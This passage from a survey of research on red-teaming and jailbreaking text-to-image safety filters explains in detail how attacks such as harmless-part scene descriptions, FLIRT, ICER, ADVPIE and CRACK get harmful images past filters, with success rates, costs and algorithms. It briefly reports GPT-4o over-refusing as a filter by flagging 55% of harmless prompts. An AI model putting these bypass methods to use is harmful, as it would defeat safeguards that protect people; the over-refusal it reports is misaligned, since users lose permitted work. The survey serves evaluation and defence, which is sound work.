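Most of these changes would make the filters harder to study without making them better at recognising harmful requests. Only the translation step addresses either of the two attacks. Remembering rejected prompts would also stop attackers from resending one until GPT-4 rewrote it differently, but they could get around this by changing a single word. None of the six changes deals with negation, though a company could try instructing the language model to describe only what the picture should contain, so that "not a cat" became "a dog".

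Hiding the rewritten prompt disadvantages honest users. Microsoft returned it with each picture, which let customers see how the system had changed their request. Without the rewritten prompt, someone who got a Filipino man among the potatoes would not know why.

The researchers didn't test any of the countermeasures against an attack. For the delays, they checked only that standard probability distributions matched the timing of successful requests. They also suggest that companies look for accounts that, like SneakyPrompt, send many similar prompts with alternating refusals and successes. An attacker with money could spread the requests over many accounts.

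### Describing a scene in harmless parts

Deng and Chen's attack uses a language model to turn a forbidden scene into a set of harmless descriptions, without needing a series of requests to the target. Suppose a service forbids pictures of football matches. The language model first lists the people in the scene, their clothes, their movements, the objects they have with them and the background. It then replaces any word that might trigger a filter and joins the parts into fluent sentences. The resulting prompt might produce a picture of a match without mentioning football, by describing eleven people in red shirts and eleven in blue, someone swinging a foot at a ball, and a large rectangle of grass with white lines.

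Such a prompt is coherent, so it passes the check that stops gibberish. Each part is also harmless on its own, so the rewriting model has little to soften. To block the prompt, a filter has to assess the combined meaning of its parts.

Deng and Chen started with 100 prompts on violence, gore, crime, discrimination and sex, all of which DALL·E 3 and Midjourney refused. They used six language models to rewrite these into 3,600 adversarial versions and sent each version to DALL·E 3 once. The share that got through ranged from 46.8% for versions written by Qwen-14B, a fairly small model, to 76.6% for those written by Qwen-Max. GPT-4's versions got through 74.8% of the time, even though ChatGPT also used GPT-4 to screen prompts for DALL·E 3.

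Sexual prompts got through least often, at 44% for the versions GPT-4 wrote, compared with 92% for crime prompts. Deng and Chen attribute this to stricter rules. OpenAI's image classifier for sexual content may also have contributed.

On Midjourney version 6, the researchers tried only 25 prompts, and 16 of them (64%) got through. They also reused 180 of the prompts on DALL·E 3, ten times each. On average, between 78% and 98% of the attempts got through, depending on which language model had written the prompts. Every prompt passed at least six times out of ten, and half of them passed every time. The researchers had chosen these prompts for the quality of their first pictures, so the rates measure how reliably a good prompt worked when reused, not how easy it was to find one.

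The figures Deng and Chen call success rates are bypass rates, as no judge decided whether the pictures broke the rules. Instead, they measured the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each picture and of the original forbidden prompt. Ordinary harmless prompts and their own pictures averaged 0.274 on this measure, and pictures from re-used prompts scored about the same. Pictures from the first test scored lower. Those of gore and sex resembled the original request less than the others did, since a list of people, clothes and objects leaves out much of what makes such a picture explicit. The true attack success rate was therefore probably below 76.6%, but we can't tell from the paper by how much.

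The attack was cheap. At the prices the researchers used, GPT-4 could write about 28 adversarial prompts for a dollar and Qwen-14B about 83. The smaller Qwen-14B failed more often, but its successful prompts still cost less. Dividing the cost per prompt by the share that got past the filter gives roughly 2.6 cents per successful prompt for Qwen-14B and 4.7 cents for GPT-4, excluding the cost of generating the images.

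One possible defence is to run the filters on a language model's summary of a long prompt, where the forbidden scene might be easier to recognise. In a preliminary test, more than 95% of the summaries still passed the filters, although some had lost visual details. Deng and Chen also suggest checking the finished picture, which shows the whole scene at once, although this adds cost and delay.

### What replaced DALL·E 3

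Nobody can repeat these experiments through OpenAI any more. The company removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its programming interface on 12 May 2026, six months after announcing the decision, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. ChatGPT still had a separate DALL·E option after that. Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) reported that it would close on 30 August, and OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT* confirms that it is gone and directs users to ChatGPT Images, the built-in generator. The current version of ChatGPT Images, 2.5, dates from 8 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

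OpenAI recommended its GPT Image models to developers as replacements, but these don't last long either. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-image-2 on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after the date of the model's April 2026 version. It recommended two gpt-image-2.6 models instead.

DALL·E 3 may have remained available elsewhere after OpenAI removed it from its own services. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025) still listed it as an option in Bing Image Creator in November 2025. By July 2026, Bing used Microsoft's own model by default (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash*, 2026), but the announcement doesn't say whether users could still choose DALL·E 3. In February 2026, when the model was already due for retirement on Azure, a customer asked Microsoft for the exact date (Nico,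 *Confirmation on DALL·E 3 retirement timeline and extension policy (Azure OpenAI)*, 2026).

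## 2023 to 2026: why fixed prompt collections go out of date and how benchmark keepers renew them

OpenAI now replaces its image models within months, but researchers still test new models with prompts that people wrote in 2022. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports running all 4,703 I2P prompts on four open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. The paper describes them as jailbreak prompts, although ordinary users wrote them for a model that had no prompt filter. Fixed prompt sets take few resources to run and make comparison easy, but a low score becomes harder to interpret as the set gets older.

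### Four fixed sets

I2P dates from 2022. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected a smaller set of prompts for *Unsafe Diffusion*, a study of four open models. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* followed in October 2025 with larger sets.

| Set | Harmful prompts | Main sources | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | Stable Diffusion users | Measure how often a model makes inappropriate pictures |
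| Unsafe Diffusion | 934 | Message-board posts, Stable Diffusion users, a template | Compare open models under deliberate misuse |
| JailbreakDiffBench | 5,750 | Older sets, Discord and Reddit | Compare filters and attacks |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 6,432 | Older sets, GPT-4o | Test models, defences and filters on 14 kinds of harm |

To build I2P, Schramowski and colleagues searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures, for 26 words and phrases describing seven kinds of inappropriate content. They collected the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each search term and removed duplicates. Lexica matches search terms to pictures rather than their prompts, so many of the prompts never mention the subject. Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts toxic. I2P is still useful for comparing how open models handle the kinds of prompts people wrote in 2022.

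I2P's category labels are less reliable. *PromptGuard* describes reclassifying the prompts because some labels were wrong, and leaving out the sexual ones because of their low quality. Jin and colleagues had people relabel the whole set. The labelers put 35.1% of the prompts under copyright, which wasn't an I2P category, and called another 36.3% safe or irrelevant. The share labeled sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%. The new labels seem to describe the prompts' wording, though, and I2P was partly meant to catch implicitly adversarial prompts, so those called safe or irrelevant may still be useful.

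The Unsafe Diffusion prompts are more direct. Qu and colleagues took 500 prompts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, choosing toxic posts that read like captions and that Stable Diffusion illustrated most faithfully. They added 404 prompts from Lexica, 30 made by filling in a template, and 500 harmless photo captions for comparison. Their classifier flagged about 22% of the pictures generated from the three harmful groups and 0.5% of those from the captions.

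The worst model depended on the prompt group: Latent Diffusion for 4chan (22.0% flagged), Stable Diffusion for Lexica (39.3%) and DALL·E mini for the template (76.7%). The Lexica prompts came from Stable Diffusion's own users, so it isn't surprising that they worked best on that model. The set remains useful for testing openly hateful or political requests, but a ranking based on only one of its groups would be misleading.

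JailbreakDiffBench has 3,750 harmful prompts, 2,000 adversarial ones from MMA-Diffusion and 10,000 harmless ones from real users. The harmless prompts make it particularly good for testing prompt filters. When Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o as a filter, it caught 91% of the harmful and adversarial prompts, more than any other filter they tried, but it also flagged 55% of the harmless ones. A set of only harmful prompts would not have shown this over-refusal. According to *InGuard* (2026), most image-safety sets contain only risky prompts.

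T2I-RiskyPrompt started with 12,251 prompts, which GPT-4o rewrote more clearly. The team then removed near-duplicates, ran the rest on two open models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded any prompt whose pictures lacked the intended harmful content. In the paper's comparison, 74% of the pictures from the finished set were harmful, against 46% for Unsafe Diffusion and 32% for I2P. Much of that advantage comes from discarding the prompts that failed. The set's prompts usually produce harmful pictures and cover subjects such as logos and politicians, so it is suited to checking which kinds of harm a defence misses. It is much less useful for testing disguised requests, because its prompts state the harmful content clearly.

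Recently published sets can include old prompts, as both of the 2025 sets do with prompts from I2P. Combining many old sets doesn't solve this problem. *PatchBench* (2026) started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public sets for chatbots and discarded 45% of them because they were duplicate, malformed, too vague or otherwise unsuitable.

### Why scores fall

Prompts chosen because they worked once tend to succeed less often when retested, even if nobody changes the system. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 20% chance of producing a forbidden image of a cat. About 200 will work on the first try. If a tester publishes only those 200, about 40 of them will work on the second try.

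SneakyPrompt's re-use tests showed this effect on image filters that nobody had changed. A stricter entry rule helps. Six-CD, another fixed set, keeps a prompt only if at least four of five pictures are unsafe, as *InGuard* notes. A prompt with probability $p$ of producing an unsafe picture passes that rule with probability

$$5p^4(1-p)+p^5.$$

A prompt that works half the time has about a 19% chance of scoring 80% or more, so some mediocre prompts still get into the collection and will do worse later.

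Changes to the image model also affect scores. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the same 1,334 prompts on three versions of Stable Diffusion, making ten pictures per prompt. The share of pictures flagged fell from 20.9% for version 1.5 to 14.4% for version 2.1 and 11.3% for XL. The judge stayed the same and no filter blocked any prompts, so the difference came from the models. Wu and colleagues credit cleaner training data, although Stability AI hasn't disclosed how it filtered the data for XL. Some of the fall may be the selection effect again, since they chose 400 of the prompts for having already produced a flagged picture.

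In T2I-RiskyPrompt, by contrast, the share of successful prompts rose from 79% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 82% for XL and 92% for Stable Diffusion 3. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues judged images with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which checks only for sexual content. Success on T2I-RiskyPrompt's explicit sexual prompts also fell, from 98% on version 1.4 to 71% on XL. But success on prompts for bloody pictures rose from 68% to 82%, perhaps because newer models follow instructions more closely. Old prompts can therefore become less effective on one subject and more effective on another. New filters can have mixed effects too. For example, DALL·E 3 accepted some prompts that DALL·E 2 had rejected.

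The choice of judge can make an even bigger difference. Jin and colleagues tested several automatic judges on the same 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless pictures. OpenAI's moderation tool recognised 4% of the harmful ones, Q16 (one of the two classifiers behind I2P's original scores) 41%, and GPT-4o 86%. If 30% of a system's pictures actually broke the rules, the measured success rates would be about 1%, 17% and 28%, including false alarms. The low rate for OpenAI's tool may reflect different rules rather than a fault. *JailbreakDiffBench*, for example, counts pictures of political figures as unsafe, and a tool built to enforce other rules may ignore them.

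Judges can also become less accurate as the pictures change. Wu and colleagues tested an AI-image detector trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It was 98.4% accurate on fakes from that version and 36.7% accurate on fakes from Stable Diffusion XL. The detector looks for fakes rather than harmful content, so this is only an analogy, but a safety classifier trained on old pictures could have the same problem.

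The evidence that companies block published prompts is good for some attacks but weaker for large prompt sets. After Ba and colleagues reported their prompts to Midjourney, a later version greatly reduced the risk from them. Brack and colleagues found that Midjourney's banned words would block 34% of the I2P prompts, but a list of sexual words would catch many of them even if nobody at Midjourney had seen I2P. The banned words disproportionately blocked the prompts that were more likely to produce inappropriate images, and they blocked almost four times as large a share of the sexual prompts as of the hateful ones. A filter like this can therefore lower a set's score by more than the share of prompts it blocks, and change the mix of subjects in the remaining prompts.

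Rules change as well, and a prompt can lose its value when they do, because the rules define a violation. If a service starts allowing pictures of cats, a prompt that produces one is no longer a successful attack. Schramowski and colleagues wrote in 2022 that what counts as inappropriate "constantly evolves". I2P had no category for copyright or politicians, whereas T2I-RiskyPrompt, whose categories were drawn from the policies of seven companies, included both. This shows that researchers' categories differ, but it doesn't show how often a company's rule change makes a prompt obsolete.

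Published prompts may also end up in the training data of the models or filters under test. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety tests for chatbots, raises this possibility. For image generators it is still an inference, and Jin and colleagues' results illustrate why it is hard to confirm. One small text classifier caught 98% of the adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion but only 76% of ordinary sexual prompts. The classifier may have learned from published attack prompts, or the gibberish in the adversarial prompts may be easy to recognise. It still caught 95% of them after the words that aren't in a dictionary were deleted, but the remaining words form odd sequences that may also be easy to recognise. A researcher could test this by making new prompts with the same method after the classifier's training had ended and checking whether it caught fewer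 of them.

### An invented example with 200 prompts

Suppose a service forbids pictures of cats. Testers write 200 requests for cats in different scenes. For each request, a search program tries up to 30 wordings on version 1 of the service. For 120 of the requests (60%), it finds a wording that works. The testers save the best wording for each request as a fixed set.

When version 2 comes out, they send it the 200 saved prompts, and only 10 (5%) work. They then run the same search from scratch on version 2, again trying up to 30 wordings per request, and it succeeds on 80 requests (40%).

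The 5% is the success rate of someone who copies old prompts from the internet, while the 40% is for someone willing to make 30 tries, so the 40% is the figure to compare with the original 60%. The company has reduced this attacker's success rate by a third, but the saved prompts alone would suggest a reduction of more than 90%. With 200 requests in each search, the margin of error on the difference between 60% and 40% is about ±10 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real.

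If the new search had succeeded on only 12 requests (6%), it would have supported the encouraging result from the saved prompts. The testers would still need to rerun the search on version 1, because a broken search program would also give a low figure. Even then, the result would apply only to this kind of search and this number of tries.

They should also resend the saved prompts to version 1. If 96 of them (48%) worked, then 12 of the 55 percentage points lost between the first score and the second would come from saving prompts that had worked by chance, not from the new version.

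AdvUnlearn, for example, held up much better against old attack prompts than against AutoPrompt's new search. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a gap in two of Anthropic's chat models. Fixed templates for disguising a request succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts, while a search that adapted its wording succeeded on 5.0% of requests for one model and 8.5% for the other. Part of that gap arose because the search could try several wordings per request, while each template had one. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) also warns that fixed prompt sets for chatbots may substantially understate the risk from attackers who adapt.

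### Why keep old prompts at all

Searching for new prompts each time gives each system different ones, so a difference in scores may come from the search. A fixed set removes that source of variation. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) used one such set, I2P, to compare 11 models, and two produced much more inappropriate material than the rest. One had been deliberately tuned to make sexualised pictures. The other, Paella, was a surprise because it had been trained on the same data as many of the others.

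Fixed prompt sets also let other people check the work. The I2P dataset includes the settings needed to reproduce the original Stable Diffusion pictures, and other researchers could find its labelling mistakes because the prompts were public.

The third use is to catch old faults that come back. Amazon (2025) describes how staff kept updating private benchmarks for its Nova models with findings from red teaming. They wanted to avoid fitting the models too closely to the tests and to make sure the models didn't "regress against previously identified risks".

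Franco's study shows that newer versions can do worse. Two kinds of attack on the same 7,826 harmful requests succeeded 2.7% of the time against one Anthropic model and 8.2% of the time against its successor. Franco used the same judges but a newer attacking model, which may explain some of the difference. This design keeps the harmful requests fixed and generates new wording for each system, which allows a fairly good comparison without relying on old prompts.

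### Ways to renew a set

Dynabench, the platform that hosted Adversarial Nibbler, was designed for repeated rounds of human collection. People write examples that defeat the current model, developers use them to train a better one, and the next round targets the new model. This produces prompts that a program might not generate, but as with Adversarial Nibbler, each round is slow and its results are hard to compare with those of the previous round.

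JailbreakDiffBench invites other researchers to submit new prompt sets to its leaderboard. This leaves the organisers with fewer prompts to collect, but somebody still has to check the submissions. For the original data, five people judged each item and the majority decided, with a discussion if there was no majority. Researchers will also tend to submit prompts that have already worked, which brings back the selection effect.

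Another option is to hide the prompts, as the industry consortium MLCommons does with AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. It keeps the official test prompts private and provides separate ones for practice. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to block the test prompts or train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for labelling mistakes like those they found in I2P. The organiser also has to run or supervise the tests. Hiding the prompts doesn't fully protect them, because a company that runs its own service can record every prompt testers send, so the organiser would need new ones after a few rounds.

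Dated or numbered editions show when a prompt set has changed. Without them, if a benchmark keeper adds prompts every few months, two papers can report scores under the same benchmark name that aren't comparable. Most of the extra work is running each system on both the old and the new edition to show how much of a change in score comes from the prompts. The comparison has to be done before companies withdraw the older systems, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3.

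A keeper could also combine a fixed core of, say, 100 prompts with another 100 that are new each quarter. The core shows whether old faults have returned, and the new prompts show how the system handles wordings it hasn't met before. Amazon's benchmarks serve both purposes, although the company doesn't describe such a split. But each part is small. If about 40% of the new prompts work, the rate has to differ by about 14 percentage points between two quarters before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and even then one batch may be harder than the other. Doubling the number of new prompts would reduce the 14 points only to about 10.

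### When to retire a prompt

A prompt that fails on a protected system may simply be a bad prompt. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a study of chatbots, some of the ready-made attack prompts the researchers planned to use failed even on models without the new defence. They generated replacements until they had working attacks for more than 90% of the harmful requests used in training.

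A sensible rule for retiring prompts would therefore test each one several times, both on the current system and on an open model without protection:

- If the prompt works on the current system, keep it in the active set.
- If it works only on the unprotected model, move it to the fixed core, where it can reveal an old fault that returns.
- If it fails on both, rewrite or retire it.
- If the picture no longer breaks the rules, retire the prompt whatever its score.

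"Several times" needs to be a fairly large number. If a prompt fails in all of $n$ independent tries, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

At 95% confidence, a prompt that has failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63% after three tries, 26% after ten and about 5% after sixty. Testing 200 prompts sixty times each would take 12,000 pictures per system, so a benchmark keeper might do this only for prompts that had already failed on two or three versions in a row.

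Retiring failed prompts also raises the success rate of the remaining set. In the invented example, 10 of the 200 saved prompts worked on version 2. If the testers retired 150 of the failures, the same 10 successes would be 20% of the set instead of 5%, although the service hadn't changed. They would need to publish the shorter list as a new edition and rescore version 1 on it before comparing the two versions.

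## 2023 to 2026: programs that keep writing new test prompts

Retiring stale prompts shrinks a test set unless somebody writes new ones. Since 2023, researchers have built programs that write them automatically. Most of these programs repeat the same four steps. A language model proposes a prompt, and the system under test generates an image from it. A judge, usually another model, scores the image for harm, and the program uses the score to guide the language model's next proposal.

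Suppose a service forbids pictures of cats. The writer's first prompt describes a farmhouse kitchen, and the judge scores the picture 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next prompt adds a saucer of milk, and the score rises to 0.6 because something furry has appeared behind a table leg. The program keeps the saucer and adds a cushion by the stove. After a few hundred rounds, the testers have a list of prompts that produce cats on the current version of the service, and they can run the program again on the next version.

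SneakyPrompt also learned from feedback, but it only replaced words in a blocked prompt and started from scratch each time. The later programs write whole sentences, and they differ mainly in what they carry over from one round to the next.

### Successful prompts as examples

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used in-context learning, a language model's ability to continue a pattern from a few examples, to generate new test prompts without retraining the model. GPT-Neo, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, received an instruction and four example prompts written by people, and produced another prompt of the same kind. If either of two image classifiers flagged the resulting picture, the new prompt could replace one of the examples.

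The researchers compared four rules for replacing examples. Dropping the oldest example each time eventually removes all the human-written ones, and the prompts may then drift off the subject. Replacing only the newest example prevents this. A third rule, called scoring, replaces the example whose picture has the lowest harm score if the new prompt's picture scores higher. A fourth replaces the newest example, but normally only if the new prompt scores higher.

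FLIRT reports that roughly 80% of its prompts succeeded against ordinary Stable Diffusion and roughly 60% against versions protected by Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), compared with about 30% and 20% for an earlier method. These figures are out of date because the target was a model from 2022.

These success rates also don't account for repeated prompts. On SLD's medium setting, the scoring rule succeeded 90.8% of the time, but only 30.8% of its prompts were distinct. In a run of 1,000 rounds, that means about 908 successes but at most 308 distinct successful prompts. The earlier method succeeded only 23.9% of the time but hardly ever repeated a prompt, so it found at least 226. The fourth rule succeeded 56.3% of the time, and 95.1% of its prompts were distinct, so it found at least 514. The fourth rule was therefore the best of the three for building a test set.

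Testers can add other aims to the score. When Mehrabi and colleagues rewarded harmless wording as well as harmful pictures, the share of prompts that a text classifier called toxic fell from 82.7% to 6.7% on ordinary Stable Diffusion. The success rate fell too, from 93.2% to 53.6%.

### Starting from a harmless prompt

*ART* (2024) focuses on users who mean no harm but may still get a forbidden picture. Its search starts from the prompt "a pic of a cat" and a category of harm, such as violence.

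ART divides the writing between two models, a guide and a writer. The guide is a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. It receives the latest prompt and picture and writes advice on moving the picture closer to the category of harm. The writer then uses this advice to revise the prompt. Unlike the other programs, ART runs its judges only after the search has finished, and during the search it uses the guide's advice instead of a score.

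To train the two models, a guide and a writer, the developers searched the Lexica gallery for 81 keywords in seven categories. They kept the 8,183 different prompts that passed three text detectors but whose pictures at least one of three image detectors flagged. A larger language model wrote advice for turning one such prompt into another, producing about 30,000 examples for the guide. The trained guide then helped produce about 31,000 examples for the writer. Training took 22 hours on four graphics cards, and the developers could use the trained models on different image models without retraining.

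ART ran five times for each category, producing 255 prompts per category and image model. The image model made five pictures from each prompt that passed four text detectors. A prompt counted as a success if any of six image detectors flagged any of its pictures. The average success rates, on models without filters, were 56.25% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.87% for version 2.1 and 63.31% for XL.

With six detectors and five pictures, each prompt had 30 chances of a false alarm. Under the same rule, 6.3% of ordinary photo captions counted as successes on version 1.5. The detectors also disagreed widely. Of the 1,185 pictures from ART's violence prompts on that version, the Q16 detector flagged 400, while Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which looks only for sexual content, flagged 24. Many of the successes were pictures of guns, wars and ruins, and plenty of services would allow some of those.

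ART's prompts may read like those of ordinary users, but the guide has steered them towards harm for up to 50 rounds, so ART's rates don't measure how often ordinary users get harmful pictures. To estimate that, a company would have to sample real requests.

### Remembering what worked

FLIRT works from only a few examples at a time, so it loses most of what it has found. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ICER, which stores successful and nearly successful prompts in a growing memory. Each round, ICER gives the prompt-writing model three entries from the memory and has it write new versions of a prompt that failed.

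The program has to choose between entries that have often helped and entries it has barely tried. For each entry $i$, it keeps a tally of successes, $\alpha_i$, and of failures, $\beta_i$, both starting at 1. It then draws a random number

$$\pi_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i,\beta_i)$$

for every entry and uses the three with the highest numbers. The draws average $\alpha_i/(\alpha_i+\beta_i)$ and vary less as evidence accumulates. An entry with eight successes and two failures averages 0.75. A new entry averages 0.5 but can land anywhere between 0 and 1, so it beats the proven one a quarter of the time. This method, called Thompson sampling, keeps the program experimenting without wasting most of its attempts.

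ICER also requires the new picture to resemble the one the original prompt produced. Otherwise the program could abandon a difficult request and produce whatever forbidden picture was easiest.

Chin and colleagues took 466 nudity prompts from I2P that had failed on all six protected models they tested. They counted a prompt as successful if any of three pictures was unsafe. After 2,000 rounds, ICER had found a working version for 48.7% of the prompts on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), 57.4% on SLD-Max and 17.6% on AdvUnlearn. FLIRT, using the same language model to write prompts, found one for 34.6%, 42.1% and 6.2%.

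The memory accounts for part of ICER's advantage. With the same number of attempts, replacing fixed examples with the memory raised the success rate on ESD from 15.2% to 24.3% and on AdvUnlearn from 3.9% to 7.1%. The memory also made the successful prompts more varied. The researchers had a language model label the strategy behind each one, then calculated an effective number of strategies, which is low when nearly all the successes rely on the same strategy. This number was 5.4 for ICER with the memory, 1.6 for ICER without it, and 2.4 for FLIRT.

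### Learning a whole distribution of prompts

*DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, looking for many prompts at once by modeling the probability distribution of prompts that make a system fail. Training shifts probability towards prompts that cause failures, and testers can then sample as many as they need. The training objective rewards variety as well as success, since otherwise the distribution could produce the same successful prompt every time.

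Ordinary training calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the result, but a filter that only accepts or refuses gives no such information. Li and colleagues use a variant of SPSA, an older technique that estimates the effect by trial. In its standard form, the program picks a random direction $\Delta$, with each entry either 1 or −1, and moves all the parameters $\theta$ a small distance $c$ along it and then the opposite way. If $L$ is the measured result, the estimate is

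$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta+c\Delta)-L(\theta-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta.$$

This takes two measurements, however many parameters there are. Each estimate is crude, but the errors tend to cancel out over many steps. According to Li and colleagues, DREAM beat nine earlier methods on both success and variety. A later method, *JANUS*, also optimises a distribution but replaces the large, computationally demanding model that writes the prompts with a policy with far fewer parameters to learn.

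### ADVPIE: harmful picture, harmless text

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, look specifically for implicitly adversarial prompts. Their program, ADVPIE, dates from September 2026 and needs no training. If $x_t$ is the prompt in round $t$ and $\mathcal{T}(x_t)$ the picture made from it, the aim over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi\big(x_t,\mathcal{T}(x_t)\big),$$

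where $\Phi$ is 1 if the text appears safe and the picture is harmful, and 0 otherwise. The sum counts successes over the whole run, so finding many working prompts is worth more than perfecting a single one.

After each round, the judge model, Gemma 3, scores the text and the picture separately for harm, from −1 to 1, and explains the scores. The writer also receives a list of the prompts that have produced the most harmful pictures so far, which preserves discoveries from early in the run, and a comparison of the last two attempts to show whether the latest change helped.

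The program combines the two harm scores into one:

$$s_t = 0.8\,s_t^{\text{img}} - 0.2\,s_t^{\text{txt}}.$$

Suppose cats are forbidden. An explicit request produces an obvious cat and scores 0.9 for the picture and 0.8 for the text, which combine to 0.56. A prompt about a kitchen produces a half-hidden cat and scores 0.5 for the picture and −1 for the text, which combine to 0.60. The program ranks the kitchen prompt higher, even though its cat is harder to see.

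ADVPIE also changes how the writer chooses words. It assigns each prompt's combined score to every token in the prompt and keeps a running average, $\bar s$, for each token. When the writer is about to choose its next token, the program adjusts each candidate's logit $\ell$, the number that determines how likely the writer is to choose it:

$$\ell' = \ell + 0.5\,\bar s\,\sigma \times \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{1+0.5\,n} & \text{if } \bar s>0\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

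Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the logits, and $n$ reflects how often the token has already appeared. If $\bar s$ is 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 2, a token's logit first rises by 0.6, which multiplies its odds against an unadjusted token by about 1.8. When $n$ reaches 4, the increase is 0.2 and the multiplier is about 1.2. Because the bonus shrinks, the writer is less likely to repeat itself. Giving every token in a prompt the same score is crude, since "the" gets as much credit as "milk", but words that appear in both good and bad prompts should end up with middling averages.

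Both the token adjustment and the structured feedback helped. In a test on sexual content with a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the full program succeeded with 37.7% of its prompts, as judged by Gemma. The rate fell to 24.5% without the token adjustment and to 27.3% without the structured feedback. Removing only the guidance based on past scores lowered it to 21.8%, which was worse than removing all the feedback. Ma and colleagues suggest that without concrete examples of success, the writer drifts into prompts that are either ineffective or too explicit.

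### How much the judge changes the result

For the main tests, GPT-4o wrote 30 harmless seed prompts for each of 11 categories. ADVPIE revised each one for 20 rounds and made three pictures per round. A prompt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation tool passed the text and an image judge flagged at least one of its pictures. The researchers repeated the scoring with three automatic judges. Three people also assessed 220 prompt-picture pairs per model. The last column gives the share of pairs in which at least two of them found the prompt harmless and the picture harmful.

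| Model | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | Google SafeSearch | Two of three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety-trained | 30.5% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, safety-trained | 32.5% | 23.6% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% | 12.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% | 11.0% |

On FLUX, the rate is 58.7% with one automatic judge but 1.2% with SafeSearch, which mainly detects adult and violent content and so misses most of the 11 categories. The categories include politics, public health and spam, which many services wouldn't forbid. On a commercial Stable Diffusion service, with Gemma as the judge, ADVPIE scored 58.2% for spam but only 15.5% for sexual pictures. ART scored 31.5% for sexual pictures on the same service, although ADVPIE had the higher overall average, 50.5% to 40.1%.

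The human ratings also change the comparison between models. Gemma rated the two safety-trained models much safer than the two standard ones, but the majority of human raters found them no safer. With 220 pairs per model, the differences between the four models in the human ratings are within the range of chance. The columns aren't fully comparable, because the human ratings cover only a sample and count individual pairs, while the automatic rates allow three pictures per prompt. The human ratings still support the researchers' claim that ADVPIE beats FLIRT and ART, because ADVPIE came first on every model.

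Some of the gap between people and software probably comes from the prompts. Several of the published examples openly describe blood and injuries, and a person would be unlikely to call them harmless, yet the moderation tool or the service's own filter passed them.

Gemma guided ADVPIE's search and was also one of the final judges, which could have inflated ADVPIE's success rate under Gemma. But ART's search didn't use Gemma, and its success rate on FLUX still fell from 43.8% under Gemma to 31.4% under LLaVA Guard, a steeper drop than ADVPIE's. Gemma therefore seems to be a more lenient judge for any method.

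### Several filters at once

When a service with several filters refuses a prompt, the attacker usually can't tell which filter was responsible. A change that helps with one filter can also make another more likely to block the request. If the attacker replaces "cat" with a detailed description of whiskers and fur, the prompt may pass a keyword list, but the picture may show a clearer cat and fail the image check.

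*Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CRACK, which stages a debate between three language-model agents. The first revises the prompt. The second imitates a set of filters and reports which of them would block the attempt. These filters check for keywords, assess the prompt's meaning and compare the picture with forbidden concepts. The third agent judges whether the revision is an improvement overall. The program learns which kinds of revision tend to work against which filters. It has no access to the real filters, so its diagnosis depends on how accurately the second agent imitates them.

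The researchers tested CRACK on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the built-in safety checker and one extra filter at a time. On prompts from I2P, with Q16 judging success, it succeeded 99% and 90% of the time against two text filters, 95% and 89% against two image filters, and 83% against a filter that assessed text and picture together. The joint filter was the hardest to beat, perhaps because changing the words alone doesn't hide a mismatch between a harmless text and a harmful picture. But each test added only one filter to the built-in checker, so the results are weak evidence of how CRACK would perform against longer chains.

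On DALL·E 3, whose filters were unknown, CRACK succeeded with 44% of the I2P prompts when it ran a new search. When the researchers sent the successful prompts again, only 23% worked. Some probably failed because DALL·E 3 rewrote them differently, and others because they had first succeeded by luck. Most of a tester's saved prompts would therefore have failed at the next test, even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

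Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GenBreak*, trained a small writer against a public image model with three filters, two for text and one for pictures. Their work later appeared at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Earlier attacks had tended either to pass the filters with tame pictures or to produce harmful pictures from prompts that were easy to block. GenBreak therefore gives a bonus for passing all three filters, equal to the picture's harm score:

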